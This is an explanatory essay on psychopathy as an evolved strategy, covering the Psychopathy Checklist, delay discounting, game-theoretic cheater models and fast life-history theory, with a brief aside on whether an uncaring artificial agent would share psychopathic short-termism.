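# Psychopathy as a fast life-history strategy, and whether an uncaring artificial agent would share its short-termism

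## What is psychopathy, and in what ways is it short-sighted?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines callousness and deceit with impulsive, antisocial behavior. Callous people lack concern for others' welfare and feel little empathy, guilt or remorse. Most clinicians regard psychopathy as a personality disorder. Some evolutionary researchers instead argue that natural selection has preserved it because it helped people reproduce, either as a rare form of cheating among cooperators or as a "fast" strategy of having many children early, which suits dangerous conditions.

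Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, described people who had superficial charm, good intelligence and no remorse, yet failed to follow any life plan (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*). Some clever people without scruples do get ahead, but people high in psychopathy are also more likely to fail at school and work, have accidents and go to prison, so they damage their own prospects as well as other people's.

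Nerantzi (2025) observes in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* that journalists often bring up psychopaths when they write about artificial intelligence. If callousness and rashness go together for some general reason, an uncaring machine might also be rash, but it might be patient if the two are linked only because of human history.

### The Psychopathy Checklist

The standard instrument for assessing psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor interviews the person, reads the case file and rates 20 items from 0 to 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. According to *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022), a review of evolutionary accounts of psychopathy, the usual cut-off for a diagnosis is 30, though some countries use 25. Eighteen of the items fall into two moderately correlated factors, each with two facets.

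| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation |
| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse or guilt; shallow emotions; callousness and lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term plans; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
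| 2 | Antisocial | Poor behavioural controls; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility |

The two remaining items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marital relationships, count towards the total score but belong to neither factor. Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and crime weighs more heavily in it than in Cleckley's description. Cleckley thought a psychopath might never break the law.

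How many people count as psychopathic depends on the criterion a researcher uses. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples from the general population, totaling 11,497 adults, and estimated that 4.5 percent were psychopathic. With the PCL-R as the criterion, the figure was 1.2 percent. Some of the other studies used far more lenient criteria, including two in which students qualified by endorsing half of the 16 statements on a questionnaire. Ene and colleagues put the share among prisoners at 20 to 30 percent, and they report that the condition is at least twice as common in men as in women.

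Most researchers no longer believe that psychopaths are a separate class of people, although percentages like these suggest it. Psychopathic traits correspond to ordinary dimensions of personality on which everyone differs, and questionnaires designed for the general population measure much the same traits as the PCL-R does in prisons. Taxometric studies test statistically whether scores reflect two distinct groups or a single gradient, and their results generally favour the gradient. A score of 30 is therefore something like the threshold for high blood pressure, in that it helps courts and clinics make decisions but doesn't mark a natural boundary. Evolutionary theories about a distinct type of cheater fit this gradient awkwardly.

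Ene and colleagues cite heritability estimates of 40 to 60 percent for psychopathy, which means that genetic differences explain about half of the variation between people in the populations studied. The figure doesn't apply to individuals, and upbringing can alter the genes' effects. In an adoption study of 561 families, antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callous and unemotional traits in the child at 27 months, although the two had no contact. Warm reinforcement from the adoptive mother protected against those traits. Selection can act only on heritable variation, so an evolutionary account of psychopathy requires some. But most personality traits are about as heritable, so the figure is weak evidence that selection favoured psychopathy in particular.

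### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Psychopathy is partly defined by short-sightedness. Impulsivity, irresponsibility and the lack of realistic long-term plans are three separate items on the checklist, together worth up to six points. A person who scored zero on all three could still score as high as 34, but would need nearly full marks on the other items to receive the diagnosis. The checklist therefore partly guarantees a correlation between its total score and a questionnaire about impulsiveness.

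The effect is visible in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* (West, Psederska and colleagues, 2023), which assessed 479 Bulgarian adults, more than half of them former drug users, with a shorter version of the checklist. The study used eight measures of impulsivity together to predict each facet. One of the three items in the lifestyle facet is impulsivity itself. A general impulsiveness questionnaire predicted that facet with a standardised coefficient (β) of 0.28, meaning that a person one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire scored, on average, 0.28 of a standard deviation higher on the facet. For the other three facets, the coefficient was 0.05 or less.

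Short-sightedness, or short-termism, here covers steep discounting of the future, impulsivity and failure to plan.

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. Psychologists usually describe it with a hyperbolic formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of the reward, A its amount, D the delay and k the person's discount rate. The higher k is, the faster the value drops. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025), a review of discounting among offenders, describes a New Zealand study of 63 prisoners and 70 non-offenders from the community. Participants imagined a lottery win and named the later sum that would be as attractive as a smaller one paid at once. For $1,000 now, the non-offenders on average wanted $2,520 in a year, and the prisoners wanted $8,183. With V = 1,000 and D = 1 year, the formula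 gives a k of 1.52 for the non-offenders and 7.18 for the prisoners. At the prisoners' rate, $2,520 in a year is worth only about $308 today. The value drops fastest at the start. At the non-offenders' rate, the first year of delay removes 60 percent of the reward's value and the second year removes about 38 percent of what is left.

Someone can discount the future steeply without being impulsive. A person who has learned that promised money rarely arrives, for example, does well to take cash now. Impulsivity means acting on present urges without weighing later consequences, as when a smoker who cares a great deal about old age lights up anyway. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, or with tasks in which a person must press a button at one signal and hold back at another. Failure to plan means not working out the steps between a goal and its achievement. A typical test of planning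 is the Tower of London, in which the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a target in as few moves as possible. Someone can plan well and still discount steeply, like a burglar who prepares a job for weeks to get money that he will spend in a night.

Even impulsivity is probably several things. The meta-analysis *Toward a theory of distinct types of "impulsive" behaviors* (2014) found that the common questionnaires separated into three factors, and West and colleagues note that questionnaire scores typically do not correlate with performance on laboratory tasks.

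Findings conflict on whether psychopathy goes with steeper delay discounting. Sebalo and colleagues found that offenders in general tend to discount more steeply than other people, but the few studies of psychopathy among offenders were small and disagreed. In an experiment with 158 male prisoners, psychopathic men with little anxiety took the immediate reward less often than equally unanxious men without psychopathy, contrary to the stereotype, but Sebalo and colleagues rated this study the poorest in quality in their review. A study of 49 prisoners found no association. Outside prison, the links are weak. In the Bulgarian sample, steeper discounting went with slightly higher scores on all four facets (β between 0.11 and 0.15). *Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample* (Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026) offered 899 Dutch adults in their thirties hypothetical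 choices between €100 today and a larger sum in a year. Impatience predicted a general impulsivity dimension (β = 0.12), but had no significant relation to a dimension of antisocial traits made up of psychopathy, narcissism, greed and Machiavellianism, a trait of cynical, calculated manipulation. *The problems with delay discounting* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2021) argues that discount rates relate modestly to most forms of psychological trouble and are not distinctive of any. If so, a weak link would reveal little about psychopathy specifically.

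The best evidence on impulse control and planning comes from *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 50 studies with 5,694 participants. People high in psychopathy did worse on tasks that required them to hold back a response, but the gap was small, at 0.20 of a standard deviation. *Psychopathy and response inhibition* (Gillespie, Lee and colleagues) had found a similarly weak correlation of −0.14. Self-reported impulsivity is more strongly related to psychopathy. In the Bulgarian study, the strongest predictor of every facet of psychopathy was positive urgency, a tendency to act rashly when in high spirits.

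On planning tasks the gap was 0.50, the largest that Burghart and colleagues measured, though they think publication bias has inflated it. The gap was linked mainly to lifestyle and antisocial traits (0.44); for interpersonal and affective traits it was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. This contrast is uncertain, however, because the three planning studies that used PCL-type scales and reported the factors separately found a gap of 0.39 for Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective traits) and 0.52 for Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial traits). Some of the deficit may also reflect haste rather than an inability to work out the moves. In *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, a study of 214 men, those with higher lifestyle scores spent less time thinking before they began a planning puzzle.

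### Two kinds of explanation

None of these measurements shows why the traits exist. Biologists answer that kind of question with two complementary explanations. A proximate explanation describes how a trait works in a living individual, through genes, brain, hormones and upbringing. An ultimate explanation describes why selection kept the trait, in terms of fitness, which is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and through relatives. For example, the proximate explanation for why people like sugar involves receptors on the tongue and reward circuits in the brain, while the ultimate explanation is that ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more descendants.

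Proposed proximate causes of psychopathy include a weak response to other people's fear and pain, and a stress system altered by hardship early in life. The proposed ultimate explanation is that people with such traits left more descendants than they would have without them, at least under some conditions. This doesn't require any intention to have more descendants. Identifying a mechanism also doesn't show that the traits were ever a reproductive advantage, since a trait may persist as a by-product of something else that selection favoured, or because harmful mutations arise faster than selection removes them.

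Under one influential definition, whether psychopathy is a disorder depends on its evolutionary explanation. Jerome Wakefield defined a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Harm is "a value term based on social norms", while dysfunction is a matter of biological fact and means that a mental mechanism fails to do what evolution designed it to do. If selection favoured the absence of remorse, a remorseless person's mind is working as designed, and psychopathy is not a disorder in Wakefield's sense, however much misery it causes. Ene and colleagues describe one camp that takes the unusual brain responses and antisocial conduct as signs of dysfunction. A second camp replies that a brain difference is not necessarily a dysfunction, and that the evidence of disadvantage to the psychopath himself is weak. Zeigler-Hill and Young (2024), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Psychopathy*, review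 both positions and try to integrate them where they can.

One open question is whether callousness and impulsivity occur together because natural selection favoured the combination. They might instead be separate traits that share a name only because a checklist developed in prisons groups them together, or they might both result from a single developmental cause that never gave anyone a reproductive advantage.

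The other question is whether an artificial agent that doesn't care about others would share this short-termism. Nerantzi restricts her comparison to the "successful" psychopath, who lacks remorse and empathy but is neither erratic nor impulsive, so she assumes that callousness can occur without impulsivity. If the two occur together only because human ancestors who expected to die young bred early, an artificial agent, which has no such ancestors, has no reason to be impatient. But if indifference to other people and indifference to one's own future come from the same proximate mechanism, engineers could reproduce the pairing without that evolutionary history.

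## How could a minority of cheaters persist among cooperators?

The older evolutionary account treats psychopaths as cheats who prosper because most other people are honest. Harpending and Sobus (1987), in *Sociopathy as an adaptation*, argued that "sociopaths", their word for psychopaths, do well by manipulating social relationships. Evo and Proud's *Is "sick" the right word?* (2015), a blog post about the 1987 paper, quotes it as calling the condition "a psychopathology because of what sociopaths do to us", meaning that the harm falls mainly on everyone else. Harpending and Sobus also proposed that the same genes produce hysteria in women, a diagnosis psychiatrists have since dropped.

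Mealey developed this idea into a full theory in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), and the journal published 42 commentaries on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Mealey asked why, if cheating benefits the individual, ordinary people tend to feel guilty when they cheat and become friends when they cooperate. Following the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, she argued that these feelings benefit people in the long run. Nobody wants to deal with a known cheat, so everyone needs a reputation for cooperating, and guilt and affection keep most people honest enough to earn one. But once people trust signs of feeling, anyone who can fake those signs can exploit that trust. Over the generations, victims get better at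 spotting fakers, who in turn become harder to detect.

Mealey thought that this contest had produced two kinds of psychopath. Primary psychopaths inherit a temperament that makes them hard to socialise: their nervous systems respond weakly to threats of punishment, and they don't feel guilt or love. She expected a small and roughly constant share of them in every society and every social class. Secondary psychopaths carry less genetic risk and have normal emotions. They take to cheating when they grow up at a disadvantage, for example in a poor, violent or neglectful home, and find that they can't compete by honest means. Their numbers should rise and fall with social conditions. (Other authors use "primary" and "secondary" for a cold and an impulsive form of psychopathy, whatever the cause.)

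### The stable share of cheaters

Two ways of life can coexist within one species, as they do among bluegill sunfish. Ene and colleagues describe large "parental" males, which invest in growth, and small "sneaker" males, which mate quickly and leave. A parental male builds a nest and guards the eggs, but a sneaker can dart in during spawning and fertilise some of them. Sneaking works well when there are many guarded nests for each sneaker, and badly when many sneakers compete for a few nests. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the success of a trait depends on how common it is.

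In the lecture slides *Frequency Dependent Selection*, Rogers (2013) applies the same reasoning to psychopathy, using an imaginary population of farmers and thieves. While thieves are rare, stealing is easy and they leave more offspring than farmers. As they multiply, stealing gets harder, and their share of the population stops growing when a thief leaves only as many offspring as a farmer.

To calculate that share, suppose people meet in random pairs and each person either always cooperates or always cheats. Each meeting then gives a player one of four fitness payoffs. The numbers below are only illustrative.

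| Payoff | What the player does | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Cheats a cooperator | 51 | 5 |
| R | Cooperates with a cooperator | 50 | 3 |
| S | Cooperates with a cheater | 49 | 0 |
| P | Cheats a cheater | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the share of cheaters. Everyone meets a cheater with probability p and a cooperator with probability 1 − p, so the average payoffs are:

Cooperator: (1 − p)R + pS

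Cheater: (1 − p)T + pP

These are equal when (1 − p)(T − R) = p(S − P), and solving for p gives:

p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

T − R is the gain from cheating a cooperator instead of cooperating. S − P is the gain from cooperating with a cheater instead of cheating back. In the Chicken column these are 1 and 49, so p is 1/50, or 2 percent. Selection returns the share of cheaters to 2 percent whether it rises or falls. When cheaters make up 1 percent of the population, a cheater averages 0.5 more than a cooperator, and at 3 percent a cheater averages 0.5 less.

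The result depends on the game being Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. The payoffs run T > R > S > P, so two cheaters who meet get the worst outcome, and cheating stops being the better strategy once it becomes common. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, S is below P, so it's better to cheat a cheater than to cooperate with one. Cheating then has the higher average payoff at every value of p, and cheaters take over completely. The formula doesn't apply in that case, and with the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers it gives an impossible share of 200 percent.

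Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, built their model on Chicken. The disorder in their title is a psychiatric diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy but depends more on conduct. They used replicator dynamics, a rule under which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population's average payoff. For the game above, the rule is:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(1 − p)(T − R) − p(S − P)]

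The population settles at a fixed share of habitually antisocial people, and with suitable payoffs that share matches the known prevalence of the disorder, which Times Higher Education gave as 2 percent. Colman and Wilson found that the share must be low when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is very small relative to the cooperator's loss. But in the formula above, S − P has to be large for the share to be low. The harm a cheater does to a cooperator, R − S, isn't in the formula, so it doesn't imply that psychopaths are rare because they do so much damage.

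The match with prevalence is weak evidence, because the payoffs can be chosen to produce almost any figure. A prevalence of 1.2 percent, the pooled estimate for the PCL-R, requires S − P to be about 82 times T − R, while 4.5 percent requires it to be about 21 times. Nobody has measured either quantity in ancestral conditions. The model does show that cheaters can remain rare indefinitely without dying out or taking over.

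Colman and Wilson also concluded that if antisocial behaviour spreads socially rather than through genes, others will replace the offenders whom society removes, and the share of offenders will return to its previous level. They left open whether the process was biological or social, but Times Higher Education reported their conclusion as a finding that prison is futile and that people learn to be antisocial by imitation. Their conclusion assumes that prison doesn't change the payoffs. If fear of punishment cut the gain from cheating from 1 to 0.5, the stable share of cheaters would fall from 2 percent to about 1 percent.

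At the stable share, cheaters and cooperators have the same average fitness. The model therefore doesn't predict that psychopaths have more descendants than other people, and the evidence on how many children they have is mixed. The model also doesn't imply that cheating is good for the group. Rogers points out that average fitness falls as thieves spread. Individual cheaters' fitness can also vary widely around the average. In her reply in Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues' *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy* (1997), Mealey agreed that psychopathy was "a risky business" and wrote that "many psychopaths are utter failures". Those failures are compatible with her theory only if enough other psychopaths did well in the conditions in which the trait evolved.

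### Does cheating pay only for the impatient?

So far each pair has met only once, so patience has made no difference. Patience matters when the same people deal with each other repeatedly, because a cheater may lose a valuable partner.

Suppose that two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over, and that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, after which both cheat. A player's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a payoff one round later is worth relative to now. Cooperating in every round is worth:

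R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Cheating immediately brings T in the first round and P in every later one, which is worth:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cheating is better when:

δ < (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. Someone with a discount factor of 0.4 does better by cheating, which is worth about 5.7, than by cooperating, which is worth 5. At a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9.

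Among neighbours who will deal with each other for years, cheating appeals to people who care little about the future, which is a reason to expect exploitation and impatience to go together. Selection might then favour callousness particularly in people who are already impatient, because a good reputation is less useful to them.

But the threshold assumes that the cheat gets caught and cannot find another partner. If the victim instead notices the cheating with probability q in each round and otherwise continues to cooperate, then with the same payoffs, anyone whose discount factor is below 1/(1 + q) does better by always cheating. If victims notice one time in ten, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.91, so even a fairly patient person does better by cheating. A cheat who can find a new cooperator for every round gets 5 each time, while an honest player gets 3. He does better at any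 discount factor, as long as each move to a new partner reduces his payoff by less than 2. Patience may even help him, because a false identity or an elaborate fraud takes time to prepare.

In the Chicken example, cheaters persist because they keep meeting new people, and their stable share has little to do with impatience. With those payoffs, (T − R)/(T − P) is 1/51, or about 0.02. If cheating ended cooperation, it would appeal only to people who valued the next round at less than that fraction of the present one.

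One of Mealey's two explanations for the psychopath's short-sightedness was the lack of social emotions. Guilt and anxiety make cheating unpleasant at the time, so people who feel them often protect their reputations without thinking about the future. She argued that primary psychopaths, who lack these feelings, are free to take the short-term gain in every encounter. But someone without guilt who cared enough about his own future could still work out that a good reputation was worth keeping.

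Mealey also offered a physiological explanation. She thought that an under-aroused nervous system makes psychopaths seek stimulation and leaves them unable to give delayed consequences much weight. She therefore recommended swift and predictable punishment. To support making punishment more certain, she cited a National Research Council finding that a 50 percent rise in the chance of imprisonment reduces later crime twice as much as doubling the sentence. The physiological explanation came from clinical and laboratory research. Her game theory does not require it, since a cheat with excellent self-control could fill the same niche.

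Some of Mealey's evidence that cheating works concerns people who are cool rather than rash. She regarded Machiavellianism as a low-level form of psychopathy and reported that high scorers beat low scorers in most experimental contests. In one study, high scorers were also better at guessing how other people had answered a questionnaire about Machiavellian attitudes, which they did by assuming that everyone was about average. Low scorers could tell more Machiavellian people from less Machiavellian ones, but thought both groups were nicer than they were.

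From this Mealey predicted that psychopaths would do better than average against partners who change at random, and worse in repeated games with a partner they chose themselves, because they are poor at picking out cooperators. Two early experiments couldn't test the prediction because they paired psychopaths with each other. Later studies of students and prisoners, which Ene and colleagues review, found that more psychopathic people are less likely to cooperate in such games. This supports the idea that they cheat, but doesn't show whether they do so out of impatience or indifference to the partner.

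Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, complained that Mealey never specified what a cheating strategy is at the level of mental processes. She had classed spouse abuse as a form of cheating, but they thought it unlikely that genes contain a programme for it. They argued that selection must have favoured something more general, and their best guess was that she meant a mechanism that undervalues prosocial actions and overvalues antisocial ones. Such a mechanism might explain callousness, but it doesn't involve time. Zuckerman, by contrast, treated impulsivity as a central trait of psychopathy in *Is the distinction between primary and secondary sociopaths a matter of degree* (1995), combining it with sensation seeking and poor socialisation in a single broad dimension. If he was right, a theory that explains only the cheating leaves out much of the condition.

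### Cheats or fighters?

Some commentators doubted that the ancestral psychopath was mainly a cheat. Kent Bailey, in *The sociopath* (1995), proposed that psychopathy evolved chiefly through violent competition in ancestral bands, making psychopaths "warrior hawks" rather than failed cooperators. Wilson (1995), in *Sociopathy within and between small groups*, argued that people in small groups couldn't move around enough for a con man's strategy to work. However, conflict between groups may have provided a large niche for psychopathy throughout human history.

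SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* notes that Chicken has a biological version called Hawk-Dove. Two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove retreats from a hawk and shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C. The payoffs are then T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2, and the stable share of hawks is V/C, as long as C is larger than V. For hawks to make up only 2 percent of the population, the loss from an injury must be 50 times the value of the resource. With V = 2 and C = 100, this is the Chicken game from the table with 49 subtracted from every payoff.

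A cost of that size is believable when two violent men fight over something minor. It's harder to see why two con men who meet should each do so much worse than a victim would. If psychopaths are mainly con men, something else must keep them rare, and the obvious candidate is suspicion. Ene and colleagues note that cheaters become easier to detect as they become more common. Carmichael (1995), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, accepted that a small increase in cheaters would soon reverse itself in Frank's model of the emotions, but he doubted that this applied to psychopathy. He also noted that many attractive evolutionary models don't allow a small, stable share of cheaters. Without definite evidence about early human societies, he saw no basis for concluding that psychopathy had an evolutionary origin.

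Book and Quinsey (2004), in *Psychopaths*, suggested that psychopaths can follow both the cheater and warrior-hawk strategies. They reasoned that cheats should show more indignation and less empathy and altruism than other people, and that warrior hawks should also be more aggressive. To test this, they gave questionnaires to 37 psychopathic prisoners, 40 other prisoners and 42 volunteers from the community. The comparison can't clearly distinguish between the two accounts, because a warrior hawk also has little use for empathy, and a cheat may turn violent when a victim catches him. Questionnaires also can't show which behaviour, if either, helped people's ancestors to reproduce. Book later worked with other colleagues on a combined "cheater–hawk" hypothesis.

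### A type or a matter of degree?

Other critics attacked the division into primary and secondary psychopaths. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called it a logical error. An evolutionarily stable strategy, which can be a mixture of strategies, is one that a rare alternative can't displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. Crusio argued that one trait in one population can't have two different stable strategies. Two mechanisms would imply two independent traits, yet Mealey had placed both kinds of psychopath on a single genetic continuum. Baldwin (1995), in *Continua outperform dichotomies*, thought that her data showed only degrees of psychopathy, with countless mixtures of genetic and environmental causes. Plomin (1995), in *"Genetics" and DNA polymorphisms*, asked for evidence that the secondary form was less heritable.

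Mealey's response, *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not*, conceded that the secondary form is not a distinct type but maintained that the primary form is. From then on she called the primary form "psychopathy" and the secondary form "sociopathy". This answers Crusio, since selection can maintain a distinct type while other people respond to their circumstances. But it commits her to a boundary that most taxometric studies fail to find, and her original article had described the genetic predisposition as normally distributed, with psychopaths at one extreme.

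The genetic evidence doesn't settle whether cheaters are an inherited type. Crusio observed that a heritability of about 0.6 still leaves a comparable share of the variation to the environment, and that signs of low arousal are not in themselves evidence of a genetic cause. Stoltenberg objected in the 1997 exchange that heritability estimates mean little when genes and environment interact, and he counted nine studies in Mealey's own article that had reported such interactions. Mealey answered that her model had always rested on the theory of emotions and games rather than on the estimates, which took up only slightly more than one of ten pages of evidence. That is a fair reply to the claim that her model collapses without them, but it also means that the case for an inherited type depends heavily on theory.

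Sexual reproduction creates a further difficulty. In the model Rogers describes, each thief has one parent and is identical to that parent. Real people have two parents, and Ene and colleagues report that psychopathy results from many genetic and environmental influences. If a psychopath needs a particular combination of genes, reproduction will usually break it up, and most of his children won't inherit it intact. In her 1997 reply, Mealey said she expected non-additive genetic effects, which depend on such combinations, to be especially important in primary psychopathy. Yet she had explained in a footnote to her 1995 article that recombination reshuffles these effects every generation and that selection works on the additive part. She needed the combination to pass intact from parent to child, and non-additive effects make that harder.

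The equilibrium can exist without a separate type of person who cheats. The formula determines how often people cheat overall, and it is satisfied equally well if 2 percent of people always cheat or if everyone cheats 2 percent of the time. Colman and Wilson interpreted their result as a fixed proportion of habitually antisocial people, but the payoffs alone give no reason to prefer that reading. Mealey recognised this and listed five ways to maintain a mixture of strategies, including everyone cheating at random and everyone cheating when circumstances favour it. She attributed primary psychopathy to inherited differences because the behaviour appears early and persists across situations. This evidence reasonably supports her choice, but it doesn't show that frequency-dependent selection produced the differences.

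Ene and colleagues add that biologists have documented cheater types in insects and fish, but the evidence for them in highly social species is still insufficient. They think selection more likely shaped humans to adjust to their surroundings than to follow a fixed strategy. The sunfish therefore show that a cheating type can evolve, but they are weak evidence that one evolved in humans.

### Cheats in small camps

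Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history, often in groups where a cheat would have had little privacy. Ene and colleagues describe mobile foragers who live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share food and child care, and reject anyone who tries to dominate. They ostracise people who don't cooperate, and for ancestral foragers isolation could be fatal. These conditions fit the repeated game better than the one-off meeting. Partners know each other and detection is likely, so only a very impatient person would gain by cheating. Because cheating is least rewarding under these conditions, selection had less opportunity to favour it.

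Harpending recognised the problem in a 1988 chapter with the anthropologist Patricia Draper, which Evo and Proud quotes. He wrote that in foraging societies "the bearer of the trait will be readily detected and ostracized". Children in those societies also depended heavily on both parents. In one foraging population, infants whose mothers had had more than one mate died at nearly twice the rate of infants whose mothers had had only one husband. So a man who seduced and abandoned women might father many children but have few who survived.

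The same post reproduces a magazine's account of the anthropologist Jane Murphy's work among a Yupik-speaking group near the Bering Strait, who had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, steals and takes sexual advantage of women. When Murphy asked what people would have done with such a man, she was told that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking. This suggests that such men were familiar enough to have a name even in a small, isolated community, and that some of them didn't live long.

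Small camps also make it hard for selection to maintain a rare specialist. Hunt and Jaeggi, in *Specialised minds* (2022), estimated how common a type must be for frequency-dependent selection to preserve it, given the likely size of ancestral groups. They judged severe autism and schizophrenia too rare, but thought attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder was common enough to have occurred in most bands. Psychopathy is borderline by that standard. If 2 percent of people were psychopaths, scattered at random, about half of all camps of 35 people would contain none. At 1.2 percent, about two-thirds would contain none.

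These objections may have answers. Foragers moved often, so a cheat might have changed camps once people learned what he was like, though connections between camps would have limited how far he could escape his reputation. And if Wilson is right about conflict between groups, a ruthless man could have harmed outsiders while remaining useful to his own group. Ene and colleagues predict that psychopathic traits reduce fitness among hunter-gatherers who ostracise antisocial people, but they know of no study that has measured psychopathy in any small-scale society.

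## What is a fast life history, and why would it favour impatience?

The second evolutionary account of psychopathy explains psychopathic traits as part of a "fast" way of life that anyone might develop to some degree, especially after a dangerous childhood, so it doesn't require a distinct type of cheat. It draws on life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited time and energy between growing, staying alive and reproducing.

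*An Evolutionary Life History Framework for Psychopathology* (Del Giudice, 2014) sets out the most important choices. An organism can breed now, or wait until it is larger and more skilled and risk dying first. It can have many offspring or invest more in each of a few. In species with two sexes, it can seek more mates or look after the young it already has. Biologists call the resulting pattern a strategy, though a hormonal switch may be enough to set it.

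Across species, these choices tend to go together. A mouse grows fast, breeds within weeks, has large litters and soon dies, while an elephant grows slowly, breeds late and raises one calf at a time over a long life. Most other species fall roughly on a line between them, which biologists call the fast–slow continuum. Del Giudice argues that the traits cluster because each makes sense only alongside the others. An animal that must fight for mates in a place where most die young needs muscle and a willingness to take risks, while energy spent on repairing its body would mostly be wasted.

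The same reasoning favours impatience, since an animal that will probably be dead next year gains little from next year's food. Del Giudice extends this reasoning to social life, arguing that a fast strategy should make an animal less cooperative and less likely to stay with one mate. This is because exploiting others appeals most to the impatient, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If he is right, callousness and impulsivity have a common explanation, since both suit someone who is unlikely to live long.

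### From species to people

Psychologists have proposed that people also differ in how fast their life histories are, and that childhood strongly influences this. A child picks up signs of how dangerous and changeable its surroundings are, and its body and behaviour develop to suit them. Danger here means extrinsic mortality, the risk of death that an organism's choices don't change. On this view, a child who grows up amid violence, early deaths or unreliable care tends to become an adult who has sex and children early, takes risks and prefers present rewards to later ones.

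Ellis and Kramer (2025), in *The two-tiered life history model*, discuss two reasons why development might work this way. A dangerous childhood may predict a dangerous adulthood, in which case reproducing early suits the conditions a person will face. Or hardship may damage the body and shorten life directly, which makes reproducing early worthwhile even for someone who later lives in safety.

Barr and Quinsey applied the idea to psychopathy. According to Ene and colleagues, they see psychopaths as following a fast strategy that puts effort into finding mates rather than raising children. Several checklist items fit this, including superficial charm, promiscuity, many short marriages and irresponsibility. The idea also fits the fact that psychopathy is more common in men. Pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, whereas a man can father many in a short time, so he may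 gain more from pursuing new partners. But men are generally more violent and reckless than women, so the sex difference in psychopathy could be explained under any theory. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to test whether psychopathic people have fast life histories, and those questionnaires have been criticised.

Del Giudice extended the approach to mental disorders in general. He argued that they can arise at both ends of the continuum, and sorted them into a "fast spectrum" and a "slow spectrum" by the life-history strategy they go with instead of by their symptoms. He applied the scheme to autism, depression and the externalising disorders, in which people are aggressive and break rules, among other conditions. Psychopathy, with its risk-taking and short relationships, belongs at the fast end. But Del Giudice used "disorder" in its ordinary clinical sense, whether or not selection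 favoured the condition, so a place on the fast spectrum doesn't imply that psychopathy was ever an advantage. Psychopathy might be what happens when a fast strategy goes wrong.

Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023), in *The evolution of personality disorders*, describe the stronger possibility that selection acts on each life-history strategy as a whole set of coordinated physical and behavioural traits. If psychopathy were such a set, callousness and impulsivity would occur together because people with both traits left more descendants than people with only one of them.

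Del Giudice and colleagues proposed a bodily mechanism in their Adaptive Calibration Model. The body's stress system responds when a child meets danger. According to the model, frequent stress responses early in life alter gene activity and hormone levels, and in some children the system eventually settles into an "unemotional" pattern in which it responds only weakly. This spares them the strain of constant stress but also leaves them insensitive to danger, disapproval and shame, so they compete aggressively, take risks and act on impulse. The model predicts that the pattern will be more common in males.

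Some of the evidence that Ene and colleagues review fits the model. In one study, harsh and intrusive parenting in infancy predicted callous and unemotional traits at age 3, especially in children with a particular variant of a gene involved in processing fear. In another, low socioeconomic status was associated with these traits only in young people with one variant of a serotonin gene. These results suggest that hardship and genes act together, but they could also arise if hardship simply damaged the stress system. Parents may also pass on genes for callousness and treat their children harshly, which would make the parenting look more influential than it is.

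The mechanism explains recklessness better than impatience. Someone who feels no fear of arrest may rob a shop without caring any less about next year's income. That would fit the weak and conflicting findings on psychopathy and delay discounting. The theory's explanation for why a fast strategist would value later rewards less is still the risk of dying before receiving them.

### How much impatience can the risk of death explain?

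Suppose that a person faces a constant hazard m, the yearly rate of death. The chance of being alive after t years is exp(−mt), so a reward of A that arrives after t years has a present value of:

V = A exp(−mt)

A 2 percent annual hazard lowers the value of a future reward by about 2 percent for each year of waiting, so $100 is worth about $98 if the wait is one year and about $82 if it is ten.

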